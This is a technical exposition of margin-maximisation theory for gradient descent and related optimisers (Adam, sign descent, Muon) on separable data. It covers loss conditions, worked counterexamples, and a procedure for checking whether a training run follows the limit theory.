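A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any c > 0 multiplies its score by c^L, where L is the degree. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, and their degree is the number of layers. Let w now be the vector of all the weights, z_n the margin of example n, and J the total training loss. The normalised margin is the smallest z_n divided by ‖w‖^L.

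Lyu and Li study a smoothed version of it. For the exponential loss this is

γ̃ = log(1/J)/‖w‖^L

With N examples, log(1/J) is at most the smallest margin and at least the smallest margin minus log N. Suppose that gradient flow reaches J < 1 at some time. The network then classifies every training example correctly, and from that time on:

- γ̃ never falls, and it rises whenever the direction of w changes.
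- J tends to zero and ‖w‖ to infinity, so the gap between γ̃ and the normalised margin vanishes.
- Every limit point of w/‖w‖ is proportional to a KKT point of the margin problem, which is to minimise ½‖w‖² subject to z_n ≥ 1 for every example.

Unlike the theorem on deep linear networks, this one does not assume that anything converges in direction. Its conclusion is about limit points because the direction might never converge. Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky ruled this out in 2020 for gradient flow on networks built from the usual layers.

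### Why the smoothed margin never falls

The proof for the exponential loss splits the motion of the weights into a radial part along w and a tangential part perpendicular to w.

1. Differentiating z_n(cw) = c^L·z_n(w) with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, w·∇z_n = L·z_n.
2. The weights move with velocity dw/dt = Σ exp(-z_n)·∇z_n. By Euler's theorem the radial part of this velocity is Lν/‖w‖, where ν = Σ exp(-z_n)·z_n. Call the length of the tangential part T.
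3. No example's loss exceeds J, so every z_n is at least log(1/J). Therefore ν ≥ J·log(1/J), which is positive when J < 1.
4. J falls at the rate ‖dw/dt‖² = L²ν²/‖w‖² + T². Dividing by J·log(1/J) gives the rate at which log log(1/J) rises. By step 3 this is at least L²ν/‖w‖² + T²/ν.
5. L·log‖w‖ rises at the rate L²ν/‖w‖². Subtracting it from log log(1/J) gives log γ̃, which therefore rises at a rate of at least T²/ν.

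The radial motion cancels, and any tangential motion increases the smoothed margin. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter proof that avoids separating the two motions and also works for other norms.

The KKT result follows because γ̃ has an upper bound while ‖w‖ grows without limit, so there are arbitrarily late times when the tangential motion of w is negligible next to its radial motion. At those times w is nearly parallel to Σ exp(-z_n)·∇z_n, where the examples with the smallest margins have almost all the weight. So w, suitably scaled, nearly satisfies the KKT conditions.

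To guarantee an error of ε in the stationarity condition, Lyu and Li let log‖w‖ grow by an amount of order 1/ε². Since ‖w‖ grows only like (log t)^(1/L), the resulting bound on the training time is doubly exponential in 1/ε².

### A KKT point need not have the largest margin

For a linear classifier, the margin problem has only one KKT point, and it is the best solution. A network can have several. Consider a network with two ReLUs and the score

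a₁·max(0, v₁·x) + a₂·max(0, v₂·x)

The training examples are (0.96, 0.28) and (-0.96, 0.28), both with label +1. Training starts from a₁ = a₂ = 1, v₁ = (0, 1) and v₂ = (0, -1). The second unit outputs zero on both examples, so it gets no gradient and never changes. This leaves the first unit to fit both examples. By symmetry v₁ keeps pointing along (0, 1), and the normalised margin tends to 0.14. Pointing each unit at a different example would give a margin of 0.25, the largest possible value.

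The limit is not even a local optimum. The second unit's weights shrink to zero relative to ‖w‖. Moving them slightly away from zero, so that the unit responds to one of the examples, would let the first unit's weights shrink by more than the second unit's grow. Tsilivis and colleagues cite earlier work by Vardi and co-authors that also found KKT points that are not local optima.

Lyu and Li describe the limit in another way that explains this failure. They replace each input by the gradient of its score with respect to the weights, taken at the limit, and the limit is the maximum-margin direction for these new inputs. In the example, the gradient with respect to the second unit's weights is zero at the limit, so the new problem does not include that unit.

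### Checking other losses

For general losses, Lyu and Li write ℓ(z) = exp(-f(z)), so f describes the loss itself and not its slope. Let g be the inverse of f at large margins. Their condition (B3) has four parts:

1. f has a continuous derivative.
2. f'(z) > 0 at every z, so the loss is strictly decreasing.
3. For some b ≥ 0, z·f'(z) never falls as z grows beyond b, and it goes to infinity.
4. For some constant K ≥ 1, f'(y) ≤ K·f'(cy) and g'(x) ≤ K·g'(cx) whenever x and y are large enough and ½ ≤ c < 1. Halving the argument therefore cannot reduce f' or g' by more than a factor of K.

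Condition (B4) is that J < ℓ(b) at some time. It implies that every margin is then above b, and so positive. The smoothed margin becomes ℓ⁻¹(J)/‖w‖^L, and all three conclusions of the theorem hold for gradient flow.

Lyu and Li check the exponential and logistic losses. For the logistic loss,

f'(z) = 1/[(1 + exp(z))·log(1 + exp(-z))]

The denominator falls as z grows, so z·f'(z) rises for all positive z. We can therefore take b = 0, which makes the threshold ℓ(0) = log 2. Both f' and g' tend to 1, so part 4 holds.

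The table adds rows for the probit and sigmoid losses. These rows come from the direct calculations after the table, not from Lyu and Li. The last two columns give rates up to constant factors.

| Loss | Threshold for J | Growth of ‖w‖ | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | (log t)^(1/L) | 1/(t·(log t)^(2 - 2/L)) |
| Logistic | log 2 ≈ 0.693 | (log t)^(1/L) | 1/(t·(log t)^(2 - 2/L)) |
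| Probit (calculated) | log 2 ≈ 0.693 | (log t)^(1/(2L)) | 1/(t·(log t)^(2 - 1/L)) |
| Sigmoid (calculated) | 0.5 | (log t)^(1/L) | 1/(t·(log t)^(2 - 2/L)) |

**Probit.** The slope has size φ(z)/Φ(z). Its logarithm has second derivative ℓ''(z) - 1, which is negative because the curvature of the probit loss is below 1, so the size of the slope is log-concave (its logarithm is concave). Integrating a log-concave function from z to infinity gives another log-concave function, and here that integral is ℓ(z). So f = -log ℓ is convex, f' rises, and z·f'(z) rises to infinity for positive z. Again b = 0, and the threshold is ℓ(0) = log 2. For part 4, f'(z) is close to z at large margins, so halving z roughly halves f'(z), and K = 3 is enough. g' also meets the condition, since it falls as its argument grows. The general rates of Lyu and Li depend on g, which grows like √(2x) for the probit loss,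 and this gives the exponents in the table.

For the **sigmoid** loss, f'(z) = 1/(1 + exp(-z)) rises from ½ to 1 over positive margins, so K = 2 is enough for part 4, and b = 0 gives the threshold of ½ found earlier. The threshold for a linear classifier was 1, but that argument used the separating direction to bound the gradient from below at every w, and a network has no such bound in general.

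The thresholds apply to the total loss, so with 50,000 examples the average logistic or probit loss must fall below about 0.000014. This is much stricter than having no training errors. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the smoothed margin may start rising earlier. None of these results guarantees that training will reach the threshold, and the left side of the loss curve still affects whether it does.

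The weights of a network grow even more slowly than those of a linear classifier. Between t = 10^3 and t = 10^6, log t doubles, so if the rates held exactly, the weights of a three-layer network would grow by 26% with the logistic loss and 12% with the probit loss.

### Extra conditions for finite steps

Unlike the results for gradient flow, those for gradient descent with finite steps require the network to be twice continuously differentiable in its weights, except at w = 0. This excludes ReLU networks but allows units that output u² or max(0, u) raised to a power greater than 2. For a smooth network, a small enough step lowers the loss by at least a positive multiple of the squared norm of the gradient. Lyu and Li note that no such inequality is known for non-smooth networks.

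The loss must also satisfy a stronger form of part 4. In their Appendix F, Lyu and Li require f to be twice continuously differentiable, with a constant p such that

|f''(y)/f'(y)| ≤ p/y and |g''(x)/g'(x)| ≤ p/x

for all y > b and x > f(b). They state that the exponential and logistic losses qualify. A direct calculation shows that the probit and sigmoid losses do too, with p = 1. For the sigmoid loss, for example, the two ratios are 1/(1 + exp(y)) and 1/(exp(x) - 1).

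Finally, the step sizes must have an infinite sum and stay below a limit that depends on the current loss. A small enough constant step satisfies both requirements. The limit rises as the loss falls, so the steps may also grow during training.

### Several classes

With K classes, a model computes a score s_k for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The cross-entropy loss on an example of class y is

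log(1 + Σ exp(-(s_y - s_k)))

where the sum runs over the K - 1 wrong classes. The loss depends only on the pairwise margins s_y - s_k. With two classes it is the logistic loss.

If the scores are linear, s_k = w_k·x, the problem becomes binary. We stack the K weight vectors into one long vector. For each example and each wrong class k, we form a long input with x in the block for the correct class y, -x in the block for class k and zeros elsewhere. The pairwise margin is the inner product of the long weight vector with this input, so N examples become N(K - 1) binary examples.

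Soudry and colleagues show that gradient descent on the cross-entropy gives weights w_k(t) equal to ŵ_k log t plus a bounded residual. The vectors ŵ_k solve the K-class support vector machine, which minimises Σ‖w_k‖² subject to (w_y - w_k)·x ≥ 1 for every example x with class y and every wrong class k. This is the ordinary support vector machine on the stacked data.

Soudry and colleagues state the result for almost all separable datasets. However, Ravi, Scott and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Multiclass Data* that the multiclass proof assumes that the vector w̃ exists. The binary proof shows that it exists for almost all binary datasets, but this does not automatically apply to the stacked inputs, which repeat the same x in several blocks. Ravi and colleagues also assume that w̃ exists. They conjecture that it does for almost all datasets,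 and it did for all 2,000 random datasets they generated.

Their theorem extends the result beyond cross-entropy, to losses that treat all classes alike and depend only on the pairwise margins u₁, …, u_(K-1). Such a loss is a symmetric function ψ of these margins. It must be convex, smooth, non-negative and strictly decreasing in each margin, and its tail must satisfy

c(1 - Σ exp(-u_j))·exp(-u_i) ≤ -∂ψ/∂u_i ≤ c·exp(-u_i)

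once all the margins are large. For cross-entropy, -∂ψ/∂u_i is exp(-u_i)/(1 + S) with S = Σ exp(-u_j). The condition holds with c = 1, by the same inequality as for the logistic loss.

| Loss | ψ(u) | Sum of binary losses? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | log(1 + Σ exp(-u_j)) | No |
| Multiclass exponential | Σ exp(-u_j) | Yes, exponential |
| PairLogLoss | Σ log(1 + exp(-u_j)) | Yes, logistic |

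Ravi and colleagues show that all three losses have the required tail. The multiclass exponential loss is not smooth everywhere, so the step size must again be small relative to the initial loss.

For the last two losses, the binary theorem applies directly to the stacked examples. Its version for all separable datasets gives the limiting direction without assuming that w̃ exists. The theorem of Ji and colleagues on the regularisation path gives the same limiting direction for a sum of probit losses over the pairs. Ravi and colleagues leave the question open for other multiclass losses without an exponential tail.

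The binary theorem does not need the loss to be convex, but they leave open whether their multiclass theorem does. As stated, the multiclass theorem does not cover the loss equal to 1 minus the softmax probability of the correct class, which is the sigmoid loss when there are two classes.

Multiclass losses with the same tail can have different guarantees after a finite number of gradient descent steps. *Multiclass Loss Geometry Matters for Generalization of Gradient Descent in Separable Classification* (2025) gives bounds on the test loss that depend on the norm used to measure the smoothness of the loss. The step size in its bound for cross-entropy is 1/12 for any number of classes k, but 1/(6k) for exponential-tailed losses that are smooth in the Euclidean norm. With 1,000 classes, the step size for cross-entropy is 500 times larger.

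For homogeneous networks, Lyu and Li treat cross-entropy as a logistic loss. They replace the pairwise margins of an example with the single number -log Σ exp(-(s_y - s_k)), which is never larger than the smallest pairwise margin. The logistic loss of this number equals the cross-entropy. The threshold is again log 2, and the margin problem requires every pairwise margin to be at least 1.

### Networks that are not homogeneous

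Bias terms, residual connections and smooth activations such as GELU break homogeneity. In a residual connection, a block of layers adds its input to its output, so the score contains terms of different degrees. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to networks in which the highest-degree term eventually dominates.

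Their main condition relaxes Euler's theorem. If F is the score on a training input, a network is near-homogeneous of degree M when

|w·∇F - M·F| ≤ p'(‖w‖)

for some polynomial p of degree at most M with non-negative coefficients. The error then grows no faster than ‖w‖^(M-1), while the score can grow like ‖w‖^M. The definition also limits the growth of F and its gradient. Common convolutional networks such as VGG meet it, and so do residual networks without batch normalisation.

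The total loss J must fall below exp(-p_a(‖w‖)), where p_a is a polynomial of degree at most M - 1 computed from p. This is stricter than the threshold for a homogeneous network, which needs only J < 1. For instance, a network with two weights a and v, a residual connection and the input x = 1 has the score F = av + v. Here M = 2 and w·∇F - 2F = -v, so p'(r) = r is enough and p_a(r) = r. When ‖w‖ = 5, the total loss must be below exp(-5), or about 0.0067.

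From that point on, a modified normalised margin increases under gradient flow, the weights grow like (log t)^(1/M), and w/‖w‖ converges. If the network's gradient is also continuous and close to homogeneous at large weights, the limit is proportional to a KKT point of a margin problem. That problem depends only on the highest-degree part of the score, which in the example is av. The residual connection affects the path but not the final margin problem. Similarly, in a ReLU network with biases, only the first-layer biases remain in the highest-degree part.

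Cai and colleagues prove similar results for gradient descent on twice differentiable networks. Their results hold for any fixed step size η, as long as the loss first falls below a threshold proportional to 1/η.

Normalisation layers and the softmax function do not meet the definition because their outputs are bounded, so attention layers that use softmax do not meet it either. The theorem therefore does not apply to standard transformers, which use normalisation layers and softmax attention.

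All these proofs are for the exponential loss. For homogeneous networks, replacing log(1/J) with ℓ⁻¹(J) was enough to extend the proof to the logistic loss. The same replacement may work here, since the two losses nearly agree when J is very small, but a proof would also have to control the lower-degree terms.

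## Changing the step size or the optimiser

The theorems on gradient descent assume steps small enough that the loss falls at every step. With larger steps, two losses that share a right tail can behave in opposite ways. Changing the optimiser can also lead to a different classifier. A result that transfers between losses under small-step gradient descent therefore needs to be checked again when the step size or optimiser changes.

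### Large constant steps

Neural networks often train with steps so large that the loss oscillates as it falls, a regime called the edge of stability. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss still finds the maximum-margin direction at any constant step size. The loss eventually falls like 1/t and the direction error like 1/log t, as with small steps. Their proof assumes that the support vectors span the inputs and have positive coefficients, though they conjecture that neither condition is necessary.

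The exponential loss has no such guarantee. Wu and colleagues use two training examples, (γ, 1) and (γ, -1), both with label +1, whose maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). The exponential loss goes to infinity if γ is below 1/4, the step size η is at least 4, and training starts with w₁ between 0 and 2 and |w₂| at least 1. The sign of w₂ then flips at every step, and |w₂| stays at least 2γw₁, so the direction of w never approaches (1, 0).

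The table shows w₂ for all four losses with γ = 0.2 and η = 10, starting from (0, 1). This step size is above the small-step limits for the logistic loss (4) and the probit loss (1), but just below the limit for the sigmoid loss (10.4).

| Loss | After 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | -22.5 | 1.7 × 10^10 | overflow | overflow |
| Probit | -11.4 | 96 | -814 | 2 × 10^11 |
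| Logistic | -3.6 | 5.8 | -4.1 | 0.18 |
| Sigmoid | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.25 | -0.004 |

The outcome depends on the loss at negative margins, because every overshoot in w₂ gives one example a negative margin. With the logistic loss, each step moves w₂ in the direction of zero and the gradient for w₂ never exceeds 1 in size, so |w₂| never exceeds the larger of its starting value and η. w₁ grows at every step, which shrinks the slopes of the loss at both examples until the oscillation dies out. From then on, w₂ follows gradient descent on exp(w₂) + exp(-w₂) with ever smaller steps, and it tends to zero for any η.

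With the exponential loss, the correction grows exponentially with the overshoot, so each swing is much larger than the last. Wu and colleagues do not treat the probit loss, but the table shows that it can diverge too. Its slope on a badly misclassified example is about |z|, so each swing in this run is roughly 8.5 times the previous one.

The sigmoid loss cannot blow up like this because its slope is bounded, but a large step can give an example a very negative margin, where the slope is close to zero. With η = 100, the second step leaves the example (0.2, 1) with a margin of -12.7, and bringing that margin back to zero takes about 3,000 more steps.

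Large steps also save time with the logistic loss. Wu and colleagues prove that the component of w along the maximum-margin direction is at least (log t + log(ηγ²/2))/γ, so making the step size η 1,000 times larger raises this bound as much as training 1,000 times longer. However, the constants in their other bounds can grow exponentially with η.

### Losses that reach zero at a finite margin

Bao, Sakaue and Takezawa (2025), in *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses*, asked which other losses tolerate any step size. A Fenchel-Young loss starts from a convex function φ on the probabilities between 0 and 1, usually a negative entropy. The loss at margin z is the largest value of -zμ - φ(μ) over all probabilities μ. Shannon entropy gives the logistic loss. The choice φ(μ) = μ² - μ gives the modified Huber loss, which is

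- -z when z is below -1,
- (1 - z)²/4 when z is between -1 and 1,
- 0 when z is above 1.

A Fenchel-Young loss reaches zero at a finite margin m exactly when the slope of φ stays finite at μ = 0. Bao and colleagues prove that, in this case, gradient descent from w = 0 brings the average loss below any target ε at any constant step size, provided the slope of the loss is bounded and φ meets some regularity conditions. The number of steps is of order 1/√ε for the modified Huber loss and 1/ε^(1/3) for a loss built from Rényi entropy. For the logistic loss, it is of order 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. With ε = 10^-6, these orders are 1,000, 100 and 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

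The proof adapts the classical argument for the perceptron, an early algorithm for linear classifiers. While the average loss exceeds ε, some example has a loss of at least ε. Each step then moves w along a separating direction by at least ηγ/N times the slope at that example, where N is the number of examples. At a loss of ε, this slope is √ε for the modified Huber loss but only about ε for the logistic loss. If the loss reaches zero at margin m and its slope never exceeds 1, the length of w stays below (4m + η)/γ, so the average loss can exceed ε for only a limited number of steps.

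That bound on the length is also why the theorem gives no information about the margin. Because the weights stay bounded, the early steps keep their influence on the direction. For the examples (1, 0) and (0, 2) again, with the modified Huber loss and a start at zero, small steps lead to (1, ½), which happens to be the maximum-margin direction. With η = 4, the first step reaches (2, 4), where the loss is exactly zero and training ends. The normalised margin there is 0.447, half the maximum of 0.894. Bao and colleagues leave open whether these losses favour the maximum margin as the logistic loss does, and this example shows that they do not at every step size.

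Convergence at any step size does not depend on the loss's right tail either. The theorem covers the loss (√(z² + 4) - z)/2, though with a slower rate of 1/ε⁴. This loss behaves like 1/z at large margins, so its small-step limit need not be the maximum-margin direction.

Bao and colleagues also summarise a 2024 result by Wu and co-authors on what happens after the oscillations. For a fixed γ, the logistic loss starts to fall steadily after a number of steps at most proportional to the larger of η and N. It then falls roughly like 1/(ηt). Choosing η proportional to the planned number of steps T therefore gives a final loss of order 1/T², up to logarithmic factors. The result requires a loss with bounded slope, which rules out the exponential and probit losses.

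### Normalised gradient descent

With small fixed steps, the margin gap shrinks only like 1/log t because the gradient vanishes as training succeeds. Nacson and colleagues compensate by dividing the gradient by the loss:

w(t+1) = w(t) - η_t·∇L/L, with η_t = 1/√(t+1)

For the exponential loss this is nearly the same as dividing by the gradient's length. The earlier proof for gradient flow showed that, if no input is longer than 1,

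γL ≤ ‖∇L‖ ≤ L

The convergence rate follows from this bound. The ratio h_t = ‖∇L‖/L at step t lies between γ and 1, and the weights start at w = 0.

1. The curvature of the exponential loss is at most L, so one step lowers log L by at least η_t·h_t² - η_t²·h_t²/2.
2. Because γ ≤ h_t ≤ 1, the total fall in log L is at least γΣη_t·h_t - ½Ση_t².
3. The smallest margin is at least -log L, and the length of w is at most Ση_t·h_t. Dividing shows that the margin gap is at most (log L(0) + ½Ση_t²)/Ση_t·h_t, where L(0) is the initial loss.
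4. The sum of η_t² is about log t, and the sum of η_t·h_t is at least about 2γ√t.

The gap is therefore of order log t/√t. With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.1, this bound guarantees half of the maximum margin after about two million steps, whereas the earlier bound for fixed steps needed 10^74 steps. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, later normalised and accelerated methods reached rates of 1/t and log t/t².

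Nacson and colleagues proved their rate for the exponential loss only. To extend it to another loss, we need to know how that loss's slope compares with its value.

| Loss | Slope/loss at z = -10 | at z = 0 | at z = 5 | at z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Sigmoid | 0.00005 | 0.50 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Probit | 0.19 | 1.15 | 5.19 | 10.10 |

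For the logistic loss, the two-sided bound becomes γ(1 - exp(-L)) ≤ ‖∇L‖ ≤ L. Once L is below 0.1, the lower bound is at least 0.95γL, so the two ways of normalising again agree up to constants. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, give a full proof for cross-entropy when the gradient is divided by its length, with a rate of 1/√t up to logarithmic factors.

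For the **sigmoid** loss, the earlier bound ‖∇L‖ ≥ γL(1 - L) serves the same purpose, but only once L is below 1.

With the **probit** loss, the ratio of the gradient's length to the loss grows like z, so the two methods behave differently. For a single example at x = 1, starting from w = 5 with a constant η of 0.1, dividing by the gradient's length adds 0.1 to w at each step. Dividing by the loss adds about 10% of w at each step, and after 22 steps the loss is too small for double precision to represent. The proof also fails at its first step, because the curvature of the probit loss is about z² times the loss. Dividing by the gradient's length is the better choice for the probit loss, although the theorem of Nacson and colleagues does not cover it either.

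### Sign descent and Adam

Gradient descent favours the Euclidean margin because it is steepest descent in the Euclidean norm. Steepest descent in another norm moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest among vectors of length 1 in that norm. For the max-norm, which is the largest absolute entry of a vector, this direction is the vector of signs of the negative gradient's entries, and the method is called sign descent.

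Earlier work proved that each such method maximises the margin in its own norm for the exponential loss. Fan and colleagues extended this result to cross-entropy, the multiclass exponential loss and PairLogLoss, with a rate of 1/√t up to logarithmic factors when the step size falls like 1/√t. Tsilivis and colleagues proved the corresponding KKT result for homogeneous networks with the exponential, logistic and cross-entropy losses.

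More than one direction can have the largest max-norm margin, so a theorem about that margin does not always determine the classifier. In the dataset with examples (1, 0) and (0, 2), sign descent from zero raises both weights equally and so moves in the direction (1, 1). For this direction, the smallest margin divided by the largest weight is 1, the highest possible value. The direction (2, 1) also attains 1, but its Euclidean margin is 0.894, compared with 0.707 for (1, 1).

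Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared entries. It adds a small constant ε, typically 10^-8, to the denominator for stability. If ε is zero and the gradient changes slowly, each entry of the update is close to 1 or -1, as in sign descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that full-batch Adam with ε = 0 maximises the max-norm margin in polynomial time. Fan and colleagues prove the same for cross-entropy, at a rate of t^(-1/3) that does not depend on the number of classes.

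With a positive ε, Adam instead converges in direction to the Euclidean maximum-margin solution. The gradient goes to zero while ε stays fixed, so the denominator in Adam's update eventually becomes almost constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* shows when this happens for logistic loss and cross-entropy, with step sizes proportional to 1/t^a.

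| Step schedule | Updates become gradient-like | Classifier reaches a set Euclidean margin |
|---|---|---|
| a between 1/3 and 1 | After order (log(1/ε))^(1/(1 - a)) steps | After a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε |
| a = 1 | After a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε | After a number of steps exponential in a power of 1/ε |

The set margin in the last column must lie between the best Euclidean margin of any max-norm solution and the Euclidean maximum.

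The delay occurs because the weights already have a length of order log(1/ε) when the updates start to approximate gradient steps. Gradient descent has to move a comparable distance to turn a vector of that length, and the distance it moves grows only logarithmically with the sum of the step sizes. In experiments on eight synthetic datasets with a = 1/2 and ε = 10^-11, 83% of the gap in Euclidean margin remained when the updates were within about 6% of a pure gradient step. In practice, the max-norm result can therefore describe the classifier better than the true limit does.

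The point at which Adam starts to behave like gradient descent depends on the right tail of the loss. The slope of the logistic loss falls to 10^-8 at a margin of 18.4, while the slope of the probit loss reaches that value at 5.9. Adam should therefore start to behave like gradient descent at a much smaller weight norm with the probit loss, but these papers do not analyse that case.

### Mini-batches

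Most training computes each gradient from a small batch of examples. Plain stochastic gradient descent keeps the Euclidean limit if its steps are small enough, according to earlier work cited in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*. Sign descent can fail completely, and the paper gives a counterexample with two data points, which in binary form are (1, -0.1) and (-0.1, 1), both labelled +1.

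With one example per batch, the first example always moves the weights along (1, -1) and the second along (-1, 1). If the weights start at zero, they remain a multiple of (1, -1), so the two examples have opposite margins and at least one is always misclassified or on the boundary. The paper states this for cross-entropy, but sign descent ignores the size of the slope, so the same failure occurs for every strictly decreasing loss. Full-batch sign descent moves along (1, 1) and immediately classifies both examples correctly.

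Momentum, a running average of past gradients, largely repairs the problem. With m batches per pass through the data, the paper guarantees a margin of at least

γ - 2(1 - β)·m(m² - 1)·R

in the limit, where β is the momentum parameter, γ the largest margin in the chosen norm and R a bound on the sum of the absolute entries of any input. For ten batches and γ = 0.5R, this is positive only if β exceeds 0.99975. The condition is cautious, since β = 0.99 was enough in an experiment with ten batches. Variance reduction, which corrects each batch gradient with a full gradient from the start of the pass, recovers the full-batch limit exactly but with a slower guaranteed rate.

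Batching also affects which classifier Adam converges to. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studies logistic regression with one example per step and constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier instead of the max-norm one. In the paper's approximation for very long averaging of the squared gradients, the norm whose margin per-sample Adam maximises depends on the data. The paper also proves that Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, keeps the max-norm limit at any batch size. The proof assumes that training cycles through the same batches in a fixed order, and with random reshuffling the guarantee is only approximate.

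### Muon

Muon is an optimiser for weight matrices, popular for training language models. In its ideal form, it takes the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of the gradient matrix and updates along UVᵀ, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm (the largest singular value), so by Fan and colleagues' theorem on spectral descent it maximises the spectral margin.

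Implementations approximate UVᵀ by dividing the gradient by its Frobenius norm (its Euclidean length as one long vector) plus a constant ε of about 10^-7, and then applying a polynomial five times. *From Spectral to Frobenius* proves that this version converges to the Frobenius maximum-margin direction, the same limit as gradient descent. When the gradient is much smaller than ε, the polynomial acts almost linearly, so each update is a gradient step plus an error of order ‖∇L‖². The errors have a finite sum, so the weights stay within a bounded distance of a gradient descent run.

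The result covers the logistic and exponential losses, with a different upper bound on the step size for each. For the logistic loss and inputs of norm 1, the bound is at most 4ε divided by the slope of the repeated polynomial at zero. That slope is about 485 for the standard polynomial, so the proof requires η below roughly 10^-9, far smaller than the steps people use. In the paper's experiments, the Frobenius limit also appeared at η = 0.05, which the proof does not cover.

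Setting ε to zero does not restore the spectral margin. On a single example equal to the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the ratio between the solution's diagonal entries is 2 for the Frobenius solution and 1 for the spectral solution. Five rounds of the standard polynomial give a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, which matches neither. A simpler cubic polynomial recovers the spectral margin, even with a positive ε, if the number of rounds grows logarithmically during training. The proof is for the exponential loss. The schedule it uses requires 69 rounds at step one million.

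### Which losses the proofs cover

No theorem in the table covers the probit or sigmoid loss. For the sigmoid loss, a proof would also have to show that the run reaches a low enough loss.

| Algorithm | Losses covered by proof | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, any constant step | Logistic | Euclidean maximum-margin direction |
| Gradient descent, any constant step | Fenchel-Young losses that reach zero at a finite margin | Loss tends to zero with bounded weights; direction can depend on the step size |
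| Normalised gradient descent, decreasing steps | Exponential, cross-entropy, PairLogLoss | Euclidean maximum-margin direction |
| Sign descent, full batch | Cross-entropy, multiclass exponential, PairLogLoss | Largest max-norm margin |
| Sign descent, mini-batches, no momentum | None; the counterexample applies to every strictly decreasing loss | May never separate the data |
| Signum, mini-batches | Logistic with fixed batches; cross-entropy and exponential with reshuffling | Largest max-norm margin, only approximately with reshuffling |
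| Adam, ε = 0, full batch | Logistic, cross-entropy | Largest max-norm margin |
| Adam, fixed ε > 0, full batch | Logistic, cross-entropy | Euclidean maximum-margin direction, after a long phase near the max-norm optimum |
| Adam, one example per step | Logistic | Depends on the data; Euclidean on some datasets |
| Muon, exact UVᵀ | Cross-entropy, multiclass exponential, PairLogLoss | Largest spectral margin |
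| Muon, fixed number of rounds, ε > 0 | Logistic, exponential | Frobenius maximum-margin direction |
| Muon, cubic polynomial, growing number of rounds | Exponential | Largest spectral margin |

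## Checking a training run: does the limit theory apply in the time available?

The limit theorems describe gradient descent as the number of steps t goes to infinity, but a real run has finitely many steps. Logged weights and losses show whether a run is following the predicted path and how far along it is. The weight norm and the training loss can match the theory long before the direction of the weights is close to the maximum-margin direction.

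### What to measure

The procedure below is for a linear classifier trained by gradient descent with a fixed step size η. The theory describes changes in terms of log t, so it is best to record values at t = 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on.

1. Count the errors on the whole training set. The theory for separable data needs zero errors, which a total loss below ℓ(0) guarantees.
2. Plot the weight norm against log t.
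3. Multiply the training loss L by ηt.
4. Compute the normalised margin.
5. Solve the hard-margin support vector machine on the same inputs and measure the angle between its solution ŵ and w. If the classifier has an intercept, append a constant 1 to every input and switch off the solver's own intercept.

For losses with a tight exponential tail, steps 2 and 3 give two estimates of the largest margin γ. The norm grows like (log t)/γ, so its slope against log t tends to 1/γ. The loss on each support vector tends to α_n/(ηt), and the coefficients α_n add up to ‖ŵ‖² = 1/γ², so ηtL tends to 1/γ². The square of the slope should therefore equal ηtL, which can be checked without a support vector machine solver. The check also works when L is an average, provided that training minimises the same average.

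| Loss | Plot that becomes a straight line | Its slope | Quantity that tends to 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, logistic | ‖w‖ against log t | 1/γ | ηtL |
| Probit | ‖w‖² against log t | 2/γ² | 2ηtL·log t |
| Sigmoid, total loss below 1 | ‖w‖ against log t | 1/γ | ηtL |
| Sigmoid, some examples lost | ‖w‖ against log t | 1/γ for the remaining examples | None; the total loss levels off near the number of lost examples |

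The next table shows the procedure for the dataset with examples (1, 0) and (0, 2), using gradient flow on the logistic loss, started at zero. For gradient flow, tL replaces ηtL.

| Time t | Weight norm | Slope since the previous row | tL | Normalised margin | Angle to ŵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | 5.46 | – | 1.285 | 0.837 | 6.6° |
| 10^4 | 10.62 | 1.121 | 1.251 | 0.867 | 3.3° |
| 10^6 | 15.77 | 1.117 | 1.250 | 0.876 | 2.3° |
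| Limit | infinite | 1.118 | 1.250 | 0.894 | 0° |

By t = 10^4, the slope and tL are within 0.3% of their limits, but the angle is still 3.3°. The slope and tL show that the run is behaving as predicted, but only the margin and the angle show how close it is to converging. A run of 100,000 steps would have to continue to about 10 billion steps to halve the angle.

If the step size changes during training, the sum of the step sizes so far replaces ηt. Several signs suggest that a run is not in the limit regime:

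- The weight norm levels off. The data may be inseparable, weight decay may be holding the weights back, or the updates may be too small for the number format.
- The training loss levels off above zero.
- The square of the norm's slope differs from ηtL, or the slope keeps changing.
- Different examples have the smallest margins at each checkpoint, so the support vectors do not yet dominate the gradient.
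- The angle levels off above zero while the norm keeps growing. The optimiser may have a different limit, as sign descent does.

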